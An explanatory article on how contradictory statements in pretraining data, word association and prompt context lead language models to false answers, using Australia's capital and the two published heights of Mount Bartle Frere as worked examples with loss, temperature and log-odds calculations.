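# How conflicting statements in training data lead language models to give false answers

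## How a model learns one answer from documents that disagree

A language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of documents, the pretraining corpus, much of which comes from the web. These documents contradict one another because some authors made mistakes, some wrote before a fact changed, and some questions have no settled answer. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) gives the example of the British prime minister, who is Boris Johnson in pages from 2020 and Rishi Sunak in pages from 2022. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that even among unambiguous factual questions, 25% retrieve conflicting evidence when put to Google. Search results differ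 from a pretraining corpus, but both draw on the same web.

A model trained on documents that disagree can end up with two answers to one question, and it can state the false one as confidently as the true one. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but many people think it is Sydney. *Talking about truth with ChatGPT* (Freiberger, 2025) uses this example, which ChatGPT suggested, to explain how a common mistake in the training text could pass into a model's answers. Freiberger adds that the example is simplified, since any decent model gets capitals right. The simplicity is useful here because two answers and a count for each are enough to work out the basic mechanism by hand.

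### What training rewards

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. During pretraining it computes, at every position in a document, a probability for each token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, Ye and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

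$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The training loss is this quantity with the sign reversed, and training adjusts the model to minimize it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. A token with a given probability adds the same amount whether the text is true or false.

Now suppose that 1,000 documents contain the words "The capital of Australia is", that 900 of them continue with Canberra and that 100 continue with Sydney. (The counts are invented.) Treat each city as a single token, and let $p$ be the model's probability for Canberra and $1-p$ its probability for Sydney. The loss on these 1,000 continuations is

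$$L(p) = -\bigl(900 \ln p + 100 \ln(1-p)\bigr).$$

The derivative of the loss is $-900/p + 100/(1-p)$, which is zero when $900(1-p) = 100p$, so at $p = 0.9$. The model with the lowest loss on this corpus therefore gives Sydney a probability of 10%. Its loss is about 325, compared with about 470 at $p = 0.99$ and 693 at $p = 0.5$. A model that gave Canberra a probability of exactly 1 would have an infinite loss, because it would give the answer in the other hundred documents a probability of zero.

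The same calculation shows that, for any number of answers, the loss is lowest when each answer's probability equals its share of the training statements, a pattern called frequency matching. Ye and colleagues similarly conclude that pretraining raises the probability of every answer that occurs in the corpus and has no step that compares the answers and selects one. *DYNAMICQA* (2024), which introduced a set of questions about changing and disputed facts, also starts from the expectation that a model's output will contain several competing answers about such facts.

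### How the model settles on one answer

The network outputs a list of probabilities, and a separate step called decoding turns the list into text. The simplest decoding method draws at random according to the probabilities, so a model that matches the frequencies in its training data will answer Sydney in 10% of samples.

Most systems also have a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable answers. It acts on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. For Canberra against Sydney, the log-odds are $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. A temperature of $T$ divides the log-odds by $T$, so $T = 1$ changes nothing. At $T = 0.5$, the log-odds double to 4.4, the ratio goes from 9:1 to 81:1, and Sydney appears in about 1.2% of samples. As $T$ approaches zero, the log-odds grow without limit. At $T = 0$, the decoder always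 takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, and Sydney never appears.

According to Ye and colleagues, a model with conflicting answers might pick at random among answers of similar probability or give the most frequent one. The same weights can produce either behavior, depending on the decoding method. If a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training documents, greedy decoding never gives a false answer that is in the minority, but always gives one that has even a small majority. If 501 of the 1,000 documents named Sydney, such a model would give the wrong answer in about half of its samples at temperature 1 and in all of them at temperature 0.

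### Why the prompt matters

So far Sydney has had a single probability, whoever asks and however they ask. Real documents come in kinds, though, and some kinds are more reliable than others. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that a model picks up on this. On their hypothesis, authors who tend to be accurate share recognisable features, such as a formal style. The model infers from the prompt which group of authors the text resembles and continues in the same vein. A stripped-down version of the idea is

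$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{k} P(k \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{answer} \mid k),$$

where $k$ runs over the kinds of text. (This assumes that once the kind is fixed, the rest of the prompt's wording makes no difference.)

This example has two kinds of text, again with invented figures. In encyclopedic text, 1% of the statements about Australia's capital name Sydney, and in casual text 30% do. If casual text supplies about 31% of all such statements, the overall share naming Sydney is 10%, as before. When a prompt suggests encyclopedic text with 95% probability, the model gives Sydney a probability of $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.30$, or about 2.5%. When a prompt suggests casual text with 80% probability, the model gives Sydney $0.20 \times 0.01 + 0.80 \times 0.30$, or about 24%.

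| Prompt | Sydney at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the corpus | 10% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Suggests encyclopedic text (95%) | 2.5% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Suggests casual text (80%) | 24% | 9% | 0% |

The wording makes the error about ten times as frequent at temperature 1, but the last column is unchanged. Even if the prompt made it certain that the text was casual, the probability of Sydney would rise only to 30%, and greedy decoding would still return Canberra. On this account, greedy decoding would return Sydney only if most statements in some kind of text were wrong and the prompt pointed strongly to that kind. If a third kind of text named Sydney 60% of the time, the prompt would need to put more than 83% of its weight on that kind, with the rest on encyclopedic text, to make Sydney the more likely answer.

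The other possibility is that the formula leaves out a cause. One candidate is how often words occur together in the training text. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), describes research showing that models favour words that frequently occur together over correct answers. Sydney and Australia often occur together in sentences that have nothing to do with capitals.

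The training loss includes no label for a statement's source, but under the formula, the model can still assign the same fact different probabilities after different openings. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, and those tokens often indicate the source.

Joshi and colleagues tested the idea by training a small network on equations from invented agents, in which every operator had a true reading and a false one. For instance, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true reading and 1 under its false one. Some agents used the true reading at least 80% of the time and others at most 20%. The researchers then fitted simple linear classifiers to the network's internal state just before it produced the answer. These recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false answer in 79% to 96%, whichever agent the equation named. As a control, the researchers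 also tried to recover the answer to an unrelated operation, and succeeded less than half the time. They conclude that the network computes both answers and then picks one. The first claim is well supported, but the second is an inference, since recovering an answer with a classifier doesn't show how the network uses it.

The toy problem was also easier than real language modeling in one respect, because each equation began with a token that identified the agent. In Alpaca, a real language model, the same team could predict from the question alone whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that balances misses against false alarms) of about 65%. That is above chance but leaves plenty of room for other influences on the answer.

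### How closely real models match frequencies

The derivation above assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss on this question. It may not, because the same weights are also used to predict every other sentence in the corpus, and a fact may appear too rarely for the model's estimate of its probability to converge. Frequency matching is therefore an idealisation, and whether models do it has to be tested by experiment.

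The most general evidence concerns a related property, calibration. When a calibrated model gives its leading answer 70% probability, that answer is right about 70% of the time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show why pretraining pushes a model towards a weak form of calibration. If the outputs to which the model gives more than some threshold probability make up a larger share of its own text than of the training text, scaling all their probabilities down by a common factor would reduce the loss. If they make up a smaller share, scaling them up would reduce it. When neither change would help, these outputs together make up the same share of both texts.

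In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of argument from tokens to meanings, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all base models, which have only been through pretraining, were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion weights.

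Calibration often failed after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a base model to answer questions and follow instructions. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base model with two post-trained versions from the same family. The version trained on example answers, with the same sort of loss as in pretraining, stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version trained further on pairs of better and worse responses did not. Post-trained models that were miscalibrated were typically overconfident. Letting a base model reason step by step on mathematics problems also spoiled its calibration, but made it underconfident. Its most common final answer was almost always right, but was only slightly more common than the alternatives. So the 90:10 split at best describes a base model that answers straight away, which is not the kind of model most people use.

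Even for base models, the evidence for frequency matching is indirect. Calibration compares a model's confidence with the correct answers, averaged over many questions, while frequency matching compares its probabilities with the counts in the corpus for each question. A model could be calibrated across thousands of trivia questions and still give Sydney a probability of 2% or 30% when Sydney is the answer in 10% of the corpus's statements. If 80% of documents repeat a myth, a model that matched frequencies would be 80% confident in a false answer, so it could not also be calibrated on that question. A direct test needs a corpus in which the experimenter has set the counts. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that, in such a test, a very small model follows frequency when every false statement fits one consistent alternative. Other experiments use invented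 biographies to test whether a statement's style changes how much it influences the model.

### Hallucination, internal conflict and context conflict

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues use essentially this definition, but they also mention another common one, in which a hallucination is output with no basis in the training data or the prompt. The answer "Sydney" is a hallucination under the first definition because it is false, but not under the second, because a hundred documents support it. Joshi and colleagues follow the second definition and use the word only for things that models make up.

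*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that every definition of hallucination depends on prior choices about what counts as true, how much of that the model has access to, and what to do when the sources of truth conflict. Nobody needs to think about these choices when the question is about a capital city, but if two heights are in print for a mountain, the choice of how to handle conflicting sources can determine whether the model made an error.

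Many hallucinations have nothing to do with conflicting documents. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the right date is in autumn. The model lacked the fact and guessed. Their theory ties the rate of such errors to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), reports no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once.

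Australia's capital appears far more than once, so this account doesn't predict an error there. But its theorems assume a corpus without mistakes. Kalai and colleagues list mistakes in the corpus as a further source of error, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but don't treat them formally, so the theorems don't cover conflicting documents. The two kinds of error should also look different when a question is repeated. A model that lacks a fact will tend to give many different guesses, as with the birthdays, while a model that has stored two answers should keep giving those two.

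*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates cases where the model's weights don't contain the correct answer from cases where they do but the model still answers incorrectly. It reports that the second kind is prevalent across models and datasets. If a model has stored both Canberra and Sydney as Australia's capital and answers Sydney, its error is of the second kind. But that category includes errors with other causes, so placing an error in it doesn't show that conflicting training data was responsible.

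A model has an internal conflict when its weights store two incompatible answers to the same question. Xu and colleagues call this intra-memory conflict and define it by behaviour: the model responds differently to inputs that have the same meaning but different wording. They name inconsistencies in the training corpus as the fundamental cause. They also list random sampling and knowledge editing, a technique for changing individual facts in a trained model, as causes.

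The behavioural definition is easy to apply but too broad. A model that has stored no birthday and guesses a different one each time would meet it. If the weights do hold two answers, the conflict is present even under greedy decoding, and random sampling merely exposes it. Figures on inconsistency have the same problem. Xu and colleagues report a 2023 result in which GPT-4 was inconsistent on 13% of commonsense questions after rewording. This shows that wording matters, but not how much of the inconsistency came from conflicting documents. There is little research on the cause itself. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of conflicts within a model's memory, compared with numerous studies of the next type.

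A context conflict is a disagreement between the prompt and what the weights store. In Liu and Roth's example, a model's weights store Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services, while a document in the prompt says that Matt Garman took over in June 2024. Someone who suspects a context conflict can read the document, remove it or add another, and *Where Knowledge Collides* singles out this control as a difference between context conflicts and internal conflicts. An internal conflict is within the weights, so there is no document to remove. If a user pastes in a travel blog that calls Sydney the capital of Australia and the model repeats it, the blog may be the whole explanation. If the user only writes in the style of a travel blog and never names a capital, an answer of Sydney has to come from the weights.

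## Australia's capital: Canberra, Sydney and the prompts that confuse them

When a model's answer of Sydney comes from its weights, the cause may be training documents that call Sydney the capital of Australia, but training text without errors can also favour Sydney.

### Text that favours Sydney

"Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false and contradicts every document that names Canberra as the capital. "Sydney is the capital of the Australian state of New South Wales" contains nearly all the same words but is true, and it is compatible with those documents because it is about a state rather than the country. GPTKB, a database of facts extracted from a language model, stores this fact as the triple (New South Wales, capital, Sydney). Writers often leave out the name of the state, so whether "Sydney is the capital" is true depends on what the rest of the passage is about.

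Association also favours Sydney, which is Australia's largest city and which writers mention more often than Canberra. Even text that correctly names Canberra as the capital can strengthen the association between "Sydney" and "capital". An encyclopedia paragraph in *TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (2025), which simplifies texts for training very small models, names Canberra as the capital and Sydney as the largest city in the same sentence. A count of documents containing "Australia", "capital" and "Sydney" would include this paragraph, along with any quiz book that states that Australia's capital isn't Sydney.

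Melbourne was Australia's seat of government until 1927, so a 1920 newspaper that places the federal parliament there was correct when it was published. It conflicts with a modern document only if the reader ignores the date. The same is true for other capitals that have moved.

The false claim that Sydney is Australia's capital appears in at least one public dataset. The *sydney* page of Dice, a collection of everyday knowledge hosted by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, lists both "be capital of australia" and "be most populated city in australia" among the properties related to Sydney. The scores next to these phrases measure their similarity to another phrase, so they don't show how many people have made the mistake.

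The error rate alone can't separate false statements from association. Suppose a model mostly follows what documents say about the capital, but gives a weight $w$ to a shortcut. The shortcut ignores the word "capital" and picks a city in proportion to how often it appears alongside Australia. Let $f$ be the share of statements about the capital that name Sydney, and let $a$ be Sydney's share of the city mentions. Then

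$$P(\text{Sydney}) = (1-w)f + wa.$$

With invented figures, a model could give Sydney a probability of 10% in either of two cases. In the first, 10% of the training statements about the capital falsely name Sydney, and the model doesn't use a shortcut. In the second, no statements are false, but the model gives a weight of 12.5% to a shortcut that favours cities in proportion to how often they are mentioned, and Sydney accounts for 80% of the mentions. Deleting every false statement would remove the error in the first case but leave it at 10% in the second. Under greedy decoding, the shortcut alone would produce Sydney only if its weight were above 62.5%.

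### The direct question and two recorded slips

Even small and old models answer correctly when asked directly for Australia's capital. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with only half a billion weights, answers Canberra in an example from Gorbett and Shirazi's *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026). In *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024), LLaMA 2 gives the same answer, as does a copy deliberately trained on false claims about the climate. LLaMA 2's answer also gives 1913 as the year Canberra officially became the capital, 14 years before parliament moved there from Melbourne. LLMpedia's *Canberra*, an encyclopedia article that Llama 3.3-70B wrote without looking anything up, also calls the city the capital.

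These are single responses, so they give no error rate, but they fit existing research on frequent facts. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) compared models of various sizes and designs, all trained on the same data. Most did about equally well on facts that were frequent in the corpus and differed mainly on the rare ones. Australia's capital is surely a frequent fact, so the Sydney error mostly illustrates how conflicting text could mislead a model, and users who ask directly are unlikely to see it. Freiberger mentions a milder possibility, that a model names Canberra but with less confidence than it should. The wording of a correct answer wouldn't necessarily reveal this.

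*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) records an error close to calling Sydney the capital of Australia. The study gave 422 very easy questions to 28 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One question was which city the Sydney Opera House is in. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote in its reasoning that Sydney "is the capital", and then settled on Petersham, a suburb of Sydney.

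The remark about the capital is true only if it refers to New South Wales rather than Australia. Either way, the model's final answer was wrong about something else. The question was not hard, since the researchers kept only questions that four ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion weights had answered correctly in every sample. DeepSeek's model gave the right answer about 95% of the time across the whole set, but it was right in all five samples on only 86% of the questions, so it was unreliable on easy questions generally. The researchers also describe a case in which a model found the right answer and then abandoned it because it checked too much, and something similar may have happened here.

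In the other slip, a Qwen2.5-0.5B model that had been trained further by Gorbett and Shirazi named Canberra as the capital, but then called it Australia's largest city. Documents that misstate the capital probably didn't cause this, because the model got the capital right. Many capitals are also their country's largest city, and Canberra is Australia's largest inland city, so the model could have picked up the mistake from true statements. The extra training may also have contributed, because it rewarded responses to which a second language model assigned high probability. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that this is not the same as rewarding correct responses.

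### Missing counts and tests

Researchers can count how often open text collections name Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital. Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, describes infini-gram, a search engine that counts exact strings in very large text collections and retrieves the documents containing them. A related tool, OLMoTrace, traces a model's output back to its training data. The most advanced models' training data is not public, but *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) suggests open collections such as Dolma and FineWeb as a partial substitute.

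There appears to be no published count of how often training data names Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital. A search for the exact words "the capital of Australia is Sydney" would also find "Many people wrongly believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney", and it would miss documents that make the mistake in other words. Someone would also have to read a sample of the documents and separate the false statements from corrections and from remarks about Sydney as the capital of New South Wales.

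There also seems to be no published test that asks current models this question indirectly. Such a test could ask whether Australia's capital is on the coast. A model that answers yes has probably substituted Sydney for Canberra. The test could also include questions with several steps, such as which of two countries has its capital further from the sea. A prompt that asks for a hotel near the harbour in Australia's capital would misleadingly suggest Sydney without naming it. A prompt that included the claim that Sydney is the capital would test a context conflict instead.

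### Association and wrong answers

Most of the evidence on association therefore comes from other facts. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied GPT-J and three smaller models whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. They counted how many documents contain both the subject of a fact and each possible answer, and asked the models to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the model's answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct answer did. For example, it named Google instead of Nokia as the owner of Bell Labs. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744.

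The proportion of such errors rose from 15% when the correct answer ranked near the top by shared documents to 95% when it ranked lowest. Part of this increase is automatic, because a lower-ranked answer has more words above it. The counts also combine the two causes that matter for Sydney, since a document that wrongly says Google owns Bell Labs counts the same as one that only mentions both companies.

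Association usually helps, though. When Kang and Choi limited the options to answers of the right type, choosing the one with the most shared documents recovered about 60% of the facts, as many as GPT-J did. This rule would fail for a country whose capital gets less attention than another city. Kang and Choi illustrate this with Canada. In their example, Toronto has 246 shared documents, Ottawa has 19, and the model answers Toronto. They label the example hypothetical, so, like the Sydney example, it doesn't record a real error.

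Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to establish causes without retraining any models. They examined three shortcuts, which are easy to apply to Australia:

- A model could repeat a sentence it has memorised, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney".
- It could complete "The capital of ... is" with the city that most often appears with that phrase, whatever the country.
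- It could name the city that most often appears with Australia, whatever the question.

Only the memorised sentence needs a document that gets the capital wrong.

To estimate the effect of the shortcut based on the subject alone, Elazar and colleagues had to separate it from the raw number of times that a subject and an answer occur together. Let $H$ record whether an answer is the subject's most frequent companion, let $C$ be the number of times the two occur together, and let $\hat{O}$ record whether the model predicts the most frequent companion. Their estimate is

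$$P(\hat{O} \mid do(H)) = \sum_c P(\hat{O} \mid H, C=c)\,P(C=c).$$

The expression $do(H)$ means the researcher sets $H$ instead of observing it. To compute the sum on the right, we consider pairs with the same count, then average over all counts.

Elazar and colleagues report significant effects for all three shortcuts across 32 models. The estimates rely on a diagram of causes that the researchers drew up themselves and revised until they agreed. If the diagram omits a cause, the estimates could be wrong. The models were also an older type that fills in a blank in a sentence, unlike chatbots, which write from left to right.

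Elazar and colleagues point out that a shortcut can be reasonable, since a model with no information about Enrico Fermi's birthplace does well to guess Rome from his Italian name. But a model trained on text containing the fact should use it, and any large web corpus states Australia's capital many times. A model that relied only on the subject, Australia, would answer Sydney to any question about an Australian city, so models that give Canberra as the capital must be using more than the subject.

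### Invented countries and capitals

A correct answer can also come from word association. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) showed this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, using invented places that no model could have read about. Their dataset has 20 pairs of facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that it is famous for its lion.

One set of training texts stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The other set stated facts indirectly, using a temporary label such as a colour. With real places, for example, a passage might say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green. Paris appears with France no more often than London or Rome does, so a model has to use the colour to work out which city is the capital.

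After training models on one set or the other, the researchers compared two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{P(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}.$$

A model that has learned the fact should give Copperton a much lower probability after "is not" than after "is", so the ratio of the second probability to the first should be well above 1. After training on the direct texts, the ratio was close to 1, even though the models strongly preferred the right city to other cities in the sentence without "not". The models had learned that the words go together, but "not" had little effect on their predictions. After training on the indirect texts, the models did distinguish the two sentences.

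The same difference appeared when the models had to use the facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | LLaMA 3 8B, direct texts | LLaMA 3 8B, indirect texts | Gemma 7B, direct texts | Gemma 7B, indirect texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 | 53.1 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question | 52.5 | 97.5 | 49.9 | 92.5 |
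| Comparison of two cities' animals | 65.0 | 84.0 | 55.0 | 68.0 |
| Two-step question | 38.8 | 92.5 | 36.2 | 81.2 |

The two-step question was which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. After training on the direct texts, LLaMA 3 8B could name the capital and each city's animal when asked directly, but it usually failed to combine the two facts. A model with 70 billion weights did no better, at 35%. In another test, using real facts recently added to Wikipedia, LLaMA 3 8B scored 75% on multi-step questions after training on indirect texts, compared with 61% after training on the original statements.

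Zhang, Li and Wu also undid the training one layer at a time. In models trained on the direct texts, answers to direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on changes in the lowest third. They then reset the upper two-thirds of LLaMA 3 8B and trained it on the same texts again. Its multiple-choice score rose from 58% to 71%, and its two-step score from 39% to 51%. They take this as evidence that learning the association had stopped the model from learning the fact properly.

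None of the texts named a wrong capital, however. Copperton was both the associated city and the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether a model would choose an associated city over the stated capital. The models also learned each new fact from a few templates, whereas a pretraining corpus mentions Canberra in many more ways and probably teaches the fact more thoroughly. Still, as in the experiment, a model that correctly answers a direct question about Australia's capital may fail an indirect one.

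### Removing facts from the training data

A stricter test offers the model a plausible wrong answer next to the right one. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) included such a test in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, a study of whether models carry facts from one language to another. They took a model with 572 million weights, trained on English text, and continued its training on Persian text. For some versions, they first removed information about 500 chosen facts from the Persian text.

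The test for each fact compared five sentences that differed only in the answer, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the easier version of the test, the wrong answers came at random from other facts of the same type. In the harder version, the wrong answers were close to the right one. For capitals, these included the country's largest non-capital city, the capitals of neighbouring countries and cities often mistaken for the capital, so Sydney would be an obvious alternative to Canberra.

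In English, before any training on Persian, the model chose correctly 68.8% of the time with random alternatives and 55.2% with close ones. The facts were the same, so the 13.6-point difference comes from the alternatives. Oji and colleagues attribute it to association. For example, a model can link a Persian name to Iran, which is enough to pick the right Iranian city from a random list but not from a list of Iranian cities.

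The difference covers all 20 types of fact and doesn't show how often the model chose a country's largest city. Also, in the results for capitals that the researchers discuss, the model is given a city and has to name its country. The wrong answers are therefore countries, so the model can't choose a large non-capital city by mistake.

Removing text from the Persian corpus had these effects on the percentage of correct answers in Persian:

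| Persian training text | Share removed | Close alternatives | Random alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Persian training | – | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| With neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 8.09% | 28.0 | 35.2 |
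| Without a random selection of other sentences | 7.79% | 47.2 | 61.4 |

Removing random sentences made almost no difference, so having less text can't explain the other losses. With close alternatives, removing every sentence that named both the subject and the answer lowered the score by 6.6 points, and removing every sentence that named the subject lowered it by 14.2. Oji and colleagues suspect that after the first of these removals, the model still learned from documents that named the subject in one sentence and the answer in another. If so, deleting every sentence that contains both "Australia" and "Sydney" wouldn't fully remove their association either.

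In one comparison, when the model had to complete a statement, replacing sentences about the subject with neutral ones gave lower scores than deleting them. Replacement gave slightly higher scores than deletion when the prompt was a question with an answer.

### How much of the error comes from contradiction

There is no measured figure for Sydney. Oji and colleagues deleted evidence for true facts, and Zhang, Li and Wu used texts that contained no rival capitals, so neither experiment tested what happens when documents disagree. The effect Elazar and colleagues found for memorised sentences is more relevant, because a model could memorise a false sentence in the same way. But their result concerns facts in general and doesn't show that any model has done this with Sydney.

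Measuring the effect of contradiction directly would require at least two models trained on the same corpus, except that one model's copy would omit the statements that call Sydney the capital of Australia. The effect would be the difference between the probabilities the two models assign to Sydney. A third model, trained with the false statements but fewer other mentions of Sydney, would show how much association adds. The comparison would also need indirect prompts, because models make hardly any errors on the direct question.

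If current models do answer "Sydney" to indirect prompts, we shouldn't assume that contradictory training data is the cause. Sydney's association with Australia and true statements that it is the capital of New South Wales could produce the same answer even if no document in the corpus got Australia's capital wrong.

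## A mountain with two published heights

Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, has two published heights, and a blogger has recorded how much probability two of OpenAI's models gave to each. This example is more useful than the capital of Australia because models rarely answer "Sydney" when a user asks directly, which leaves little to measure.

### The survey and the old figure

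The official height was 1,622 m until a new survey in 2016. A record from the Queensland Department of Resources (2024) gives 1,611.204 m for a point whose coordinates match the summit. Surveyors measured this height by GPS, and the record lists its publication date as 22 July 2016.

Some sources kept publishing the old height. The hiking guide *Hiking Mount Bartle Frere* (Hiking the World, 2022) gives the new height but warns that many websites still have the old one. In April 2024, Google's *Mount Bartle Frere* information panel gave 1,611 m in its description but 5,322 feet (1,622 m) in its elevation field. The page *Mt. Bartle Frere* on Queensland's tourism website still gave 1,622 m in July 2026, ten years after the survey.

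A page from 2010 that gives 1,622 m repeats the best figure then available, so this conflict can arise without anyone being careless. Joshi and colleagues propose that models use style to estimate reliability. Such a model would have difficulty here, because the outdated height appears in official and formal prose as well as in casual writing.

### Two heights in the probabilities

The measurements come from *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, a blog post written around the turn of 2025. The writer had noticed the two heights while correcting outdated entries in Wikidata, a public database, and spent days tracing the newer one to the survey. The test prompt was the unfinished sentence "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is".

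GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, continued with "about 1,000 metres". GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did much better. It writes 1,611 as three tokens ("1", a comma and "611"), so the two published heights, 1,611 and 1,622, differ only in the third. For that token, the model's probabilities were 75.29% for 611, 23.68% for 622 and 0.13% for 613.

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct put 99% of its probability on the two published heights, which is strong evidence that it had learned both. A model that was guessing would have spread its probability over many heights, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday each time Kalai and colleagues asked.

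GPT-4o, a later model, assigned a probability of 99.3% to the token 611, 0.7% to 622, and about 0.001% to all other tokens combined. The blogger also asked it 500 times at temperature 1 and got 1,611 m in 494 answers and 1,622 m in six. These samples fit the reported probabilities, since an error rate of 0.7% would produce three or four wrong answers on average, and six or more about one time in seven.

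These figures can't show whether the models give each height in proportion to how often it appears in their training data, because OpenAI doesn't publish that data and nobody can count the pages that state each one. The fall from 24% to 0.7% could reflect newer web pages, a more capable model or different post-training.

### The bank balance

The blogger then began the prompt with an irrelevant sentence, "There is $1,622 in my bank account." GPT-4o's probability for 622 rose to 67.9%, and its probability for 611 fell to 32.1%. ChatGPT, given the same prompt, answered 1,622 m and cheerfully remarked that the balance matched the mountain's height.

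Percentages understate the size of this change because the old height started so close to zero. The log-odds of 611 against 622, without the extra sentence and then with it, are

$$\ln\frac{0.993}{0.007} \approx 4.96 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{0.321}{0.679} \approx -0.75.$$

The sentence therefore moved the log-odds by about 5.7. Since $e^{5.7}$ is about 300, it multiplied the odds of the outdated height by 300.

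| Model and prompt | 611 | 622 | Log-odds for 611 | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, plain prompt | 75.29% | 23.68% | 1.16 | 1,611 m |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 99.3% | 0.7% | 4.96 | 1,611 m |
| GPT-4o, after the bank balance | 32.1% | 67.9% | −0.75 | 1,622 m |

Under greedy decoding, GPT-4o therefore never gives the old height after the plain prompt but always gives it after the bank balance, when 622 is the more probable token. Lowering the temperature removes the occasional error after the plain prompt but makes the error after the bank balance more frequent. That error would appear in 68% of samples at temperature 1, 82% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.

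A prompt has to multiply the odds of the old height by at least 142 to reverse GPT-4o's greedy answer. A factor of 3.2 would be enough for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but the blogger doesn't report trying the bank balance on that model.

It may seem odd that a bank balance affects the answer at all. But for a perfect predictor of text, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(622 \mid s)}{P(611 \mid s)} = \frac{P(622)}{P(611)} \times \frac{P(s \mid 622)}{P(s \mid 611)},$$

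where $s$ is the added sentence. Documents often repeat their numbers. A text that gives the mountain's height as 1,622 m is more likely to have contained the figure 1,622 earlier than a text that gives 1,611 m, so the last ratio is above 1. The balance is useless as evidence about the mountain, but it can still be informative about which number comes next in a document. Whether GPT-4o's factor of 300 arose in this way is unknown.

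### The missing control

The blogger argues that GPT-4o had learned both heights as valid, so a slight change of context was enough to change which one it gave. To support this, *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* claims that a balance of $100,000 would not make the model call the mountain 100,000 m high, but the post does not report testing that prompt.

The claim is probably right, but it wouldn't show whether the model copies numbers from its prompt. A height of 100,000 m is more than ten times that of Everest, so even a model that readily copies numbers could reject it as impossible for a mountain. A useful test would set the balance to a plausible height that no document gives for this mountain, such as $1,628 for 1,628 m.

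Two simple accounts of the bank-balance result lead to very different predictions for that test. In one, a number in the prompt multiplies the odds of the matching height by 300, whatever those odds were before. GPT-4o gave all heights other than the published two a combined probability of about 0.001%, so the probability of 1,628 m would rise to 0.3% at most. The stored conflict would then be necessary for the answer to change, because only a height that already had some support could become more likely than 1,611 m.

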